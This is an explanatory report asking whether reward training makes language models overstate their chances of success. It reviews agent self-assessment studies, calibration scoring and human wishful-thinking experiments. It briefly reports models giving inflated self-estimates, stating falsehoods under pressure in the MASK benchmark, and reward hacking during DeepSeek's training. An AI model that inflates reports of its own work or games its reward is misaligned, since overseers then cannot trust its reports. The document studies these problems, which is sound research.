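# Can Training by Reward Make a Model Wishfully Overconfident About Itself?

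## What is a model's self-assessment, and how is its accuracy measured?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which work through tasks over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, often with nobody watching. Asking the model is the simplest way to find out how likely its work is to be right. The model's answer is a self-assessment, an estimate of its own success, and it is frequently too high.

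*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. A coding agent had to fix how the program handled a search identifier, and its patch (the proposed change to the code) added one plausible line. A second copy of the same model reviewed the patch, found that the line matched how the code treated similar identifiers, and estimated an 85% chance of success. The patch failed. Another copy, instructed to look for bugs, found that a later step in the program would drop the new field from its output, and estimated a 25% chance.

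The reviewer may have said 85% because it overlooked the later step and made a reasonable estimate from what it had seen. That would be ignorance, which a closer look would correct. Or training may have pushed the model toward high numbers because confident answers earned more reward than doubtful ones. The corresponding error in people is wishful thinking, in which someone judges an outcome likelier because they want it. The bug-hunting copy could read the same code, so a lack of available information does not explain the gap between 85% and 25%, but the gap alone does not show wishful thinking. One failed patch does not establish that the estimate was wrong either, since a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate will still see about one in seven of its 85% predictions fail. Distinguishing bad luck from bad judgment requires many estimates and a way of scoring them.

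### What the model estimates, and when

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It distinguishes P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. P(IK) can be compared with how often the model is right. If a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right six times, the true value is 0.6. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this number, but noted that a model might be learning how hard a question is for anybody rather than anything about itself. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own successes somewhat better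 than the other's. The effect was small, so much of what looks like self-knowledge may be knowledge of the questions.

An agent's task is longer than a question, and Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid I)$$

Here $I$ stands for the information available when someone asks for the estimate. Before the task, their estimating agent saw the task description and could read the code but not run it. During the task, it saw the working agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch in place. More information did not always make the estimate more accurate. On a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the estimating agent first put the chance of success at 45%, noting that the exact name of a setting would be hard to guess.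 After reading the patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

In this design, one copy of the model judges another copy's work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, instead asked the working agent itself, after every tool call, whether it would succeed, and after it submitted its answer, whether it had succeeded. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks before any work starts, with a prompt that tells the model to "estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully". Anyone looking for a machine counterpart of wishful thinking has to distinguish these designs, because a model reviewing another copy's patch is not, strictly, assessing itself.

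### Scoring the estimates

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. A forecaster can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, states an 80% chance of success each time, and succeeds on four. Its average estimate is 0.80 and its success rate is 0.40, so it overestimates itself by 0.40. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence by this difference, as do Kaddour and colleagues.

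The Brier score is the average squared distance between each estimate $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, with success coded 1 and failure 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each success adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the total, and each failure adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. The total is 4.0 and the average is 0.40. Lower is better, so this model does worse than one that wrote 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

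Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the estimates into bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to how many estimates it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All ten estimates fall into one bin here, and the gap is again 0.40.

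AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The model in the example gives every task the same estimate, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

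Two other ways of answering for the same ten tasks bring out what each measure picks up:

| Estimates | Average overestimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the four successes, 70% on the six failures | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.295 | 1.0 |

A constant estimate of 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless to an engineer who wants to know which patches to check. The inflated estimates in the bottom row are far more useful, because anyone who had learned the model's pattern could send every patch rated below 80% back for review. Yet that row has the worst ECE of the three. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Putting the 95% and 70% estimates in a single bin lowers the bottom row's ECE from 0.44 to 0.40. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is also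 a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief, which is especially important if the score is used for training.

Results also depend on when the model is asked. On deep-research tasks, where an agent searches through many sources, *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.85 for stated confidence at completion, while at the halfway point no measure averaged above 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts at the midpoint were a poor guide to the final result. Small samples also make AUROC estimates imprecise. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for one of their better AUROC values, 0.62, ran from 0.50 to 0.75. A sample of that size is enough to detect an average overestimate of thirty or forty points, but not most differences in discrimination.

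Measuring calibration requires only a confidence number and a right-or-wrong verdict for each item, and most benchmarks already supply the verdict. Yet *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 had included some.

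### Three things called overconfidence

Psychologists have used one word for several errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them:

- Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
- Overplacement is thinking one did better, relative to others, than one did. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
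- Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. People asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile give ranges so narrow that, on questions of this kind, the truth falls inside less than half the time.

In this report, "overconfidence" means overestimation unless otherwise noted. The data don't always separate overestimation from overprecision. Most studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of each answer, and Moore and Healy point out that on a two-option question this mixes the two errors. A person who is too sure of having chosen correctly overrates both their performance and the knowledge behind it. Studies of agents also ask about each item, but this mixes the errors less. An agent can be far too sure that its patch is broken without knowing the correct patch, so excess certainty can show up as underestimation. Moore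 and Healy's remedy is to ask for a total score over a set of items, which would be easy to adapt to models by asking a model how many of ten tasks it expects to solve.

### Belief and report

So far "confidence" has meant stated confidence, the number a model writes out. Researchers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, or from its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before. Researchers often correct for length because long answers otherwise look improbable. To estimate confidence from activations, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer is correct.

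Different measures of a model's confidence can give different results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of the same forecasting model. Both separated right from wrong about equally well, with AUROC near 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Stated probabilities above 50% were too high. Part of the probe's calibration may come from being fitted to the correct outcomes, so the gap may not mean that the model knew better than it stated. Studies also disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the model's answers stay the same.

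There is firmer evidence that something inside the model works as confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions and recorded both the token probability of the chosen answer and, in a separate pass, the model's stated confidence in it. They then offered the same questions with an option to abstain. Each measure independently predicted which questions the models would decline, although stated confidence was worse at predicting which answers were right. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the activations directly. Pushing them toward the pattern typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. Decoding the activations recovered more information than either the token probability or the stated confidence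 contained. Stated confidence is therefore a partial report of an internal state, and errors can arise in the state or in the report.

A model's report can differ from its belief. Whether language models have beliefs in the full human sense is disputed, but a working definition is enough for experiments. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt presses it to say otherwise. The benchmark first puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. It measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate and, if anything, less honest.

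The model's 85% estimate for the OpenLibrary patch could be a faithful report of a mistaken belief or an inflated report of a more doubtful one. The method of Ren and colleagues would detect the inflation only if pressure in the prompt caused it. If training had taught the model to sound sure everywhere, it would give the same inflated number in response to the neutral question, and the comparison would show no difference. Barkan and colleagues tested behavior instead. They offered models coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the models accepted and declined roughly as a rational agent would who believed the stated probabilities. This is some evidence that the numbers reflect what the models believe, although the models gave each number along with the decision and may simply have kept the two consistent.

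### How reward changes a model

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then adjust its behavior, in part by reinforcement learning, in which they repeatedly sample answers from the model, grade them, and change its parameters to make the answers with higher grades more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version in which the model produces 16 answers to each question and a program grades them. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, and the correct answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. It acts on the whole text of each answer,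 so if a correct answer contains the words "I am certain", those words become more likely too.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come from a model of human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and then trained the language model to earn higher scores from it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual reward model assumes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores differ by 1, people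 would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A penalty keeps the trained model from straying too far from its starting point. The people who rank the answers see the whole answer, including its tone, and the procedure can't distinguish answers that are right from answers that only seem right unless those people can.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), whose training used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following. A program compared the final answer with the known solution, or tested whether the response obeyed the instruction. A correct response scored 10 points and any other scored 0. For a mathematics problem, the score does not depend on how sure the model sounded, so a lucky guess stated with certainty scores as much as a careful derivation.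 Developers commonly train one model with both verifiable and preference-based rewards. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR after a round of training on preferences, and DeepSeek added preference-based rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. DeepSeek limited them to those steps because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model gets higher scores without giving better answers.

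## How do researchers tell wishful thinking from honest error in people?

People also misjudge their own prospects, and the cause is just as hard to see from the outside. Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, cite a survey in which 80% of people starting a business put their chance of success at 70% or more, although roughly two-thirds of such businesses fail within a few years. The founders may have judged success likely because they wanted it, because they overrated their own skill, or because they didn't know how often new businesses fail. Economists have developed experiments to separate these explanations, mostly by changing what a person stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same.

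### Overconfidence without a wish

Some apparent overconfidence involves no error. When Ola Svenson asked drivers to compare themselves with the other people in the room, 77% of his Swedish subjects rated themselves safer than the median driver. Only half of a group can be above its median, so many writers took such results as proof of inflated self-images. This error would be overplacement, which concerns rank, rather than overestimation. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, showed that such results do not prove that people's self-images are inflated.

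They imagine a large population of drivers divided equally into three skill groups. In any one period, a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 0.8, a medium-skilled driver with probability 0.4, and a high-skilled driver never. Nobody knows their own group at the start, so everyone gives each group a one-in-three chance. After a period on the road, each driver updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a driver who had no accident, the chance of being highly skilled is

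$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{no accident})=\frac{\frac13\times 1}{\frac13\times 1+\frac13\times 0.6+\frac13\times 0.2}=\frac59\approx 0.56$$

The same calculation gives a one-in-three chance of medium skill and a one-in-nine chance of low skill. This driver should expect an accident with probability 0.22 in the next period, compared with a population average of 0.40. Since 60% of the drivers had no accident, 60% will rank themselves above average, and all of them will have reasoned correctly. The other 40% should give themselves a two-thirds chance of low skill and a one-third chance of medium skill. The average probability that drivers give to being in the top group is therefore 0.6 × 5/9, or one-third, which matches the group's actual share of drivers.

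To show a bias, researchers therefore need a fuller account of people's beliefs than a count of those who think they are above average. If everyone reasons correctly from the same starting point, the probabilities people give to being in the top tenth must average 10%. At most 20% of them could then give themselves an even chance or better, and a larger share would show real error. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, applied tests based on this kind of model to two experiments with easy quizzes. They found more overplacement than a rational population with a good understanding of the quizzes could produce. So people sometimes overrate their standing, though the result doesn't show whether they do so because they want to.

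Benoît and Dubra (2011) point out in *Apparent Overconfidence* that the pattern commonly reverses on difficult tasks, where most people rank themselves below average, and that Bayesian reasoning can account for this too. If the three skill groups fail a test with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2, then 60% of people fail, and each of them should assign a 56% chance to being in the bottom third.

Difficulty also affects how people estimate their own scores, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a student averages 5 out of 10 on her quizzes and leaves each one with an impression of her score. The impression is right on average but noisy, and the noise is as large as the usual variation in her scores. Her best estimate is then halfway between the impression and her usual 5. On hard quizzes where she scores 2, her impressions average 2 and her estimates average 3.5, which is 1.5 too high. On easy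 quizzes where she scores 8, her estimates average 6.5, which is 1.5 too low. Moore and Healy used this reasoning to explain why people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones.

The student is nonetheless calibrated. If someone collected all the quizzes on which she estimated 3.5, her average score on them would be 3.5. She looks overconfident only if an experimenter looks at just the hard quizzes. The lower limit of zero can also distort probability estimates. For a task with a 5% chance of success, an estimate can be 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so careless guessing raises the average estimate. Both effects could arise when a language model is tested on a benchmark whose makers chose difficult tasks, so an average overestimate on such a benchmark is weak evidence of any motive.

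### Why people might come to believe what they want

Theories of motivated belief differ over what people gain from distorting their beliefs. In "Optimal Expectations," Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) model the gain as the pleasure of anticipation. A person who expects a good outcome enjoys the expectation now but makes worse decisions later. People in the model hold the beliefs that best balance this pleasure against the harm from worse decisions.

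Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, works out what this implies for someone who must predict a price, earns a bonus for accuracy, and also profits if the price turns out high. Under some simplifying assumptions, the prediction will be too high by

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\times\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight the person gives to pleasant anticipation, $\kappa$ is how much profit rises with the price, $\sigma^2$ measures the person's uncertainty, and $\alpha$ is the size of the accuracy bonus. Making the bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth of its size.

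Mayraz's own model has no such balancing. The mind multiplies the honest probability $p(s)$ of each outcome $s$ by a factor that grows with its payoff $f(s)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q(s)\propto p(s)\,e^{\psi f(s)}$$

$\psi$ measures how optimistic the person is. If two outcomes are equally likely, one pays a pound more than the other, and $\psi$ is 0.2, the person will put the probability of the better one at 55%. If the honest probability of the better outcome is 99%, the same $\psi$ raises it by only about 0.2 points, because strong evidence leaves little room for bias. For the price prediction, the bias is $\psi\kappa\sigma^2$, which grows with the stake and with uncertainty, as in Optimal Expectations, but doesn't depend on the accuracy bonus. Researchers can therefore tell the two models apart by paying people more to be right and checking whether the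 bias changes.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) proposed instead that people benefit from thinking well of their own ability because it is pleasant and helps them start hard tasks and keep at them. If so, the bias should appear in beliefs that reflect on the person who holds them, but not in a forecast of wheat prices.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011) argued that self-deception helps people persuade others, because someone who sincerely believes an exaggeration can be more convincing than someone who knows it is false. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) cites several experiments in which people formed beliefs that helped them win arguments or persuade others, including work by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) and *Strategically delusional* by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020). Of these theories, the one about persuasion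 is closest to the situation of a model whose reward depends on convincing a grader.

### Separating the stake from the performance

According to Heger and Papageorge, most studies of overconfidence mix it with optimism, or wishful thinking, because they examine situations such as starting a business, where people both want a good outcome and can influence it. Optimism can affect beliefs about any outcome a person prefers, including the toss of a coin, while overconfidence concerns only the person's own performance, whether or not anything depends on it.

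Heger and Papageorge separated the two with computerized jars of white and black balls. They asked 125 people at Washington University in St. Louis how likely various numbers of white balls were to come out of a jar. Everyone took part in all four of these conditions:

| | No prize for white balls | Prize more likely with white balls |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know the contents of the jar | Baseline | Payment |
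| Correct answers to quiz questions add white balls | Performance | Combined |

The simplest Baseline jar held one white ball and one black ball, and the computer drew one of them. The Payment condition used the same jar but gave participants a lottery ticket whose chance of winning rose with the number of white balls drawn. Participants could see what was in the jar, so anyone who put the chance of white higher than in the Baseline condition was being optimistic. In the Performance condition, participants answered a question from a book of intelligence puzzles, and a correct answer added a second white ball to the jar. They did not learn whether they had answered correctly, so their estimate for the draw showed how well they thought they had done. The Combined condition had both the question and the lottery ticket. Other jars held more balls, with three questions and three draws.

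In every condition, the experimenters paid for accuracy with 10 minus ten times the squared difference between the report and the outcome. A report of 70% earned 9.1 if the event happened and 5.1 if it did not. Under this rule, which is based on the Brier score, people who are indifferent to risk earn the most on average by reporting honestly, but people who dislike risk shift their reports toward 50%. Heger and Papageorge dealt with this by comparing each person's reports with the same person's Baseline report for the same jar, which also removes the effects of poor arithmetic. They also paid two dollars for each correct quiz answer so that nobody would fail a question on purpose to be sure of what was in the jar.

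Before any statistical adjustment, the prize alone had almost no effect on average. Reports rose by 0.3 percentage points in the Payment condition, 3 in the Performance condition and 2 in the Combined condition. Adjusting for the type of jar and the order of the conditions raised these figures to 6, 9 and 9 points. The average effect of wishful thinking depends so heavily on the adjustment that it is not a firm finding.

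The differences between people were clearer. Those who shifted 10 points further toward white when white paid also shifted about 6.6 points further when their own answers filled the jar. Some of this could be an artefact, because both shifts are calculated by subtracting the same Baseline report, so any error in it would push them in the same direction. Heger and Papageorge checked by using the Baseline report as a control variable instead of subtracting it, and the relationship remained. In the Combined condition, optimism and overconfidence each helped predict people's reports when the other was held constant.

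They then asked how often a researcher would be wrong if they ran only the Combined condition and called every upward shift overconfidence. In 9% of observations, an underconfident person would look overconfident, and in 6% an overconfident person would look underconfident. Another 7% showed a bias in the Combined condition but none in the Performance condition, and 7% showed the reverse. These add up to 29%, which the paper's abstract gives as 30%.

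Optimism may not explain all of these cases, because people's reports are noisy and two noisy measurements of the same quantity will sometimes fall on opposite sides of zero. Benoît and Dubra's objection also applies to the labels. A person might be 60% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong. The jar still holds one white and one black ball, so the true chance of white is 50%, but the person should report 60%, the average of 50% and 67% weighted by that confidence. Heger and Papageorge would count this as overconfidence, even though someone who is right 60% of the time when 60% sure has made no mistake. The experiment shows convincingly that a preference for an outcome can distort a measure of overconfidence, but the 30% is a rough estimate of how often it changes the label.

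### Assigning the stake at random

In Mayraz's experiment, 145 Oxford students saw charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the price on a later day. In half of the sessions the students played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they played bakers, who earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same 12 charts and were offered the same bonus for accuracy. Ignorance of wheat, misreading of charts and faulty arithmetic should have affected farmers and bakers equally. Self-image should have played no part, because the students had no influence on the price.

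Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap is under 4% of the range, but chance would very rarely produce it (p = 0.0002). It was larger on the charts that people found hardest to predict (£635) than on the others (£269), as both of Mayraz's formulas imply.

Cautious students had a reason to report a less favorable price than they expected. A farmer who predicts a low price collects the accuracy bonus if the wheat sells badly, so the prediction works as insurance. Such hedging would make wishful thinking look smaller than it is. After the experiment, 13 students admitted that they had not always reported their best guess. Mayraz left them out of the main analysis, and including them reduces the gap to £390.

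Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £2 and then £5 did not reduce the bias. The estimated gaps were £298, £569 and £645, too imprecise to show a real increase but clearly inconsistent with the steep fall that Optimal Expectations predicts. The more confident students showed the larger bias, with a gap of £628 against £276 for the less confident. This is evidence against the explanation that students saw the task as hopeless and simply wrote down the price they hoped for, because the least confident would then have shown the largest bias.

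Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, report that a later attempt to replicate Mayraz's result found a tendency toward pessimism instead, and that another experimenter found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. They noticed that laboratory studies had mostly offered people something to win, while the field evidence for wishful thinking usually concerned something to fear, such as a disease. So they ran five experiments in which most of the 1,714 participants faced a possible harm.

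Engelmann and colleagues asked participants which of two types of pattern they saw on a screen. One type signaled a possible harm, and the experimenters varied which. In the first experiment, participants judged whether a briefly flashed striped patch leaned left or right. In some blocks a left-leaning patch meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock, and in others a right-leaning one did. Answers did not affect the shock, so participants could gain only by answering correctly. The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Because each type of pattern was sometimes the threatening one, a general habit of answering "left" could not produce this difference.

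| Experiment | Participants | Possible outcome | Task | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Loss of £1 | Overall tilt of eight patches | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Loss of £1 | Majority color among 100 dots | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Loss of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | About 14 |
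| 5, gains | 300 | Gain of £0.50 | Tilt of one patch | About −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. This bias was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the first experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest tilts and about 2.5 for the others. That experiment also paid people to report honestly how sure they were of each answer, and their confidence showed a bias of similar size. People differed in how biased they were, and in the later experiments a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their bias in the other half, which would not happen if the differences were random error.

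Engelmann and colleagues had expected money to discipline the bias. In their model, as in Optimal Expectations, people weigh the comfort of a belief against its cost, and the amount of wishful thinking is

$$W=\frac{2\,\sigma_z\,q\,Z}{M+2\lambda(s)}$$

where $\sigma_z$ is how prone the person is to anxiety, $q$ the chance of harm if the threatening pattern appeared, $Z$ how bad the harm is, $M$ the prize for a correct answer, and $\lambda(s)$ the mental effort of self-deception, which rises with the clarity $s$ of the pattern. The model was right about clarity. It was wrong about $M$, at least in the first three experiments, where raising the prize by a factor of 20, 80 or 200 made no detectable difference. People had noticed the prize, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when it was large. Nor did the size of the loss matter much. A £5 loss made people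 more anxious than a £0.10 loss but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.

In the fourth experiment, extra effort could help because people had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. The larger prize reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted answered correctly 88% of the time and showed no significant bias at either prize. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time and stayed as biased as before. Because people chose whether to count, this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it fits the finding on ambiguity. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the advantages and drawbacks of fooling themselves, and that a prize helps only when it leads them to collect better evidence, which reduces wishful thinking.

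The fifth experiment gave two groups the same distribution of earnings, framed as losses for one and gains for the other. One group began with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a loss pattern appeared, while the other began with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a gain pattern appeared. The first group showed the usual bias, but the second was slightly better at recognizing the patterns that brought no gain. Hedging may explain this reversal, since someone who reports "no gain" can at least hope for the accuracy prize. Consistent with this, the reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who said they enjoyed risk. Whatever its cause, the reversal makes it hard to argue that people think wishfully about anything they would like to be true.

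### Good news, bad news and messages that carry no news

Other researchers have looked for motivated belief in how people learn. If wishes distort beliefs, flattering evidence should change people's beliefs more than unflattering evidence of the same strength. In a typical experiment, people take an intelligence test and estimate their chance of having scored in the top half. They then receive a hint that is usually right, and estimate again.

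Even a perfect reasoner can appear biased in such an experiment. If the hint is right three times in four, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a good hint and to 25% after a bad one. But someone who starts at 20% should rise to 43% or fall to 8%, a gain of 23 points against a loss of 12. This person seems to give good news more weight, yet has followed Bayes' rule exactly. Comparing changes in the odds avoids this problem, because a good hint multiplies the odds by three and a bad hint divides them by three, wherever the person starts. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) reported that people discount bad news about their future lives, but critics have argued that unbiased Bayesian updating could explain the findings.

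Studies with better controls still disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Thaler reviews them in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). David Eil and Justin Rao (2011), Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) and one other team found that people do. Seda Ertac (2011), Alexander Coutts (2018), Kai Barron (2020) and two more teams found no support for this. Subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. Eil and Rao studied intelligence and attractiveness, while Barron studied the chance of winning money, which does not reflect a person's abilities. But subject matter cannot explain all of it, because some of the negative results also came from feedback on performance.

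Thaler blames the method. People adjust too little to information of any kind, which can hide the effect of a motive. A person who starts at 50% might move to 65% after the good hint and 38% after the bad one, when the correct figures are 75% and 25%. The two movements differ by only 3 points, but they fall short by 10 and 13 points. Evidence for motivated memory is more consistent, including work by Florian Zimmermann (2020) on how people recall past feedback. It suggests that the distortion may often arise after people receive information, when they decide what to remember or whether to look for more.

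To remove the sluggishness, Thaler designed messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. For a question about the participant's own performance, the test works like this:

1. The participant guesses how many of 100 other people they outscored, choosing a number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose they choose 60.
2. The computer secretly picks one of two sources. True News always tells the truth and Fake News always states the opposite.
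3. The participant sees a message such as "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 60."
4. The participant estimates the probability that the message came from True News, and earns more for an accurate estimate.

By the participant's own account, the truth is as likely to be above 60 as below it. True News would therefore send this message half the time, and so would Fake News, so the message contains no clue about its source. Thaler writes the participant's estimate as

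$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{True}\mid x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{True})+\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{True})}{P(x\mid\text{Fake})}+\varphi\,\Delta m$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, $x$ is the message, $\Delta m$ is how much more attractive it would be for the message to be true than false, and $\varphi$ is the person's susceptibility to such motives. The middle term is the logarithm of one, which is zero. If people trust flattering messages more than unflattering ones, only the last term is left to explain it. Underreacting to evidence can't produce the difference, because there is no evidence to underreact to.

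About 1,000 Americans took the test on nine political topics, such as crime and climate change. They rated messages that favored their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6). The result held up a year later with new participants. In a further experiment by Thaler, participants answering questions about their own performance rated flattering messages 8.5 points more likely to be true, although this estimate was less precise (standard error 2.7).

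The average combines very different results for men and women. Thaler (2020), in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, found that men trusted flattering messages about their performance about 12 points more than unflattering ones, while women trusted both equally. On average, men also overestimated their rank by 5.8 places out of 100, while women's estimates were accurate. On politics, men and women were equally biased. So the same people can show no apparent bias on one subject and a strong bias on another, depending on what they find attractive to believe. Participants who overestimated their rank the most also tended to show the strongest bias. This is only a correlation, but it links motivated reasoning to overestimation, which the message test cannot measure directly.

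The test depends on people reporting their first guess honestly. If someone privately expects to beat 70 people but writes 60 out of modesty, the message "greater than 60" is more likely to be true, and trusting it is sensible. Thaler checked for misreported guesses and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the political results. On neutral topics, people's trust in the messages fell between their trust in favorable and unfavorable political news.

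Thaler also used the test to find out which motives matter. Participants guessed at facts that were pleasant or unpleasant but had little to do with them, such as the survival rate of children with leukemia. They trusted good news no more than bad news. Their trust in good news was 0.2 points lower, with a standard error of 0.7, which rules out an effect even a third as large as those for politics and self-image. When Thaler surveyed other people, most expected the good news to make people happier, so pleasantness alone does not seem to be enough to make people trust news more.

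This counts against the simplest version of the anticipation theory and in favor of self-image and persuasion as motives. But they cannot be the only motives, because the participants in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments had no reputation to protect when they misread a striped patch. Those participants did have something to fear for themselves, unlike people reading a statistic about other people's children.

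### The signs of a motivated belief

The most direct sign of wishful thinking is that people's errors shift with what they stand to gain or lose. If the evidence stays the same and the experimenter decides at random what a person will gain from, honest mistakes should not line up with the gains. The case is stronger if the same people's errors reverse when the stakes are reversed, as they did when Engelmann and colleagues switched which pattern carried the threat. A neutral condition also helps, because a gap between two groups, such as Mayraz's farmers and bakers, does not show which group's judgments have shifted. In their second experiment, Engelmann and colleagues included trials on which nobody could lose money. With a large prize for accuracy, people were right on 71.2% of these trials but only 60.3% of the patterns that threatened a loss, so the threat had made them worse at identifying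 the patterns.

Motivated error should also grow as the evidence becomes more ambiguous. Ordinary error grows too, so researchers need to look at the gap between people with opposite stakes. If harder charts make everyone less accurate but the gap between farmers and bakers stays the same, the extra error comes from the difficulty of the charts. If the gap widens, people are relying more on what they want to be true as the evidence becomes less clear.

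Whether a bias persists when people are paid for accuracy is much less informative. In most of these experiments, people kept their self-serving beliefs even when those beliefs cost them money, so a bias that survives a large bonus may be either motivated or honest. A shrinking bias is just as hard to interpret, because the bonus may have made people look more carefully, which corrects honest mistakes as well.

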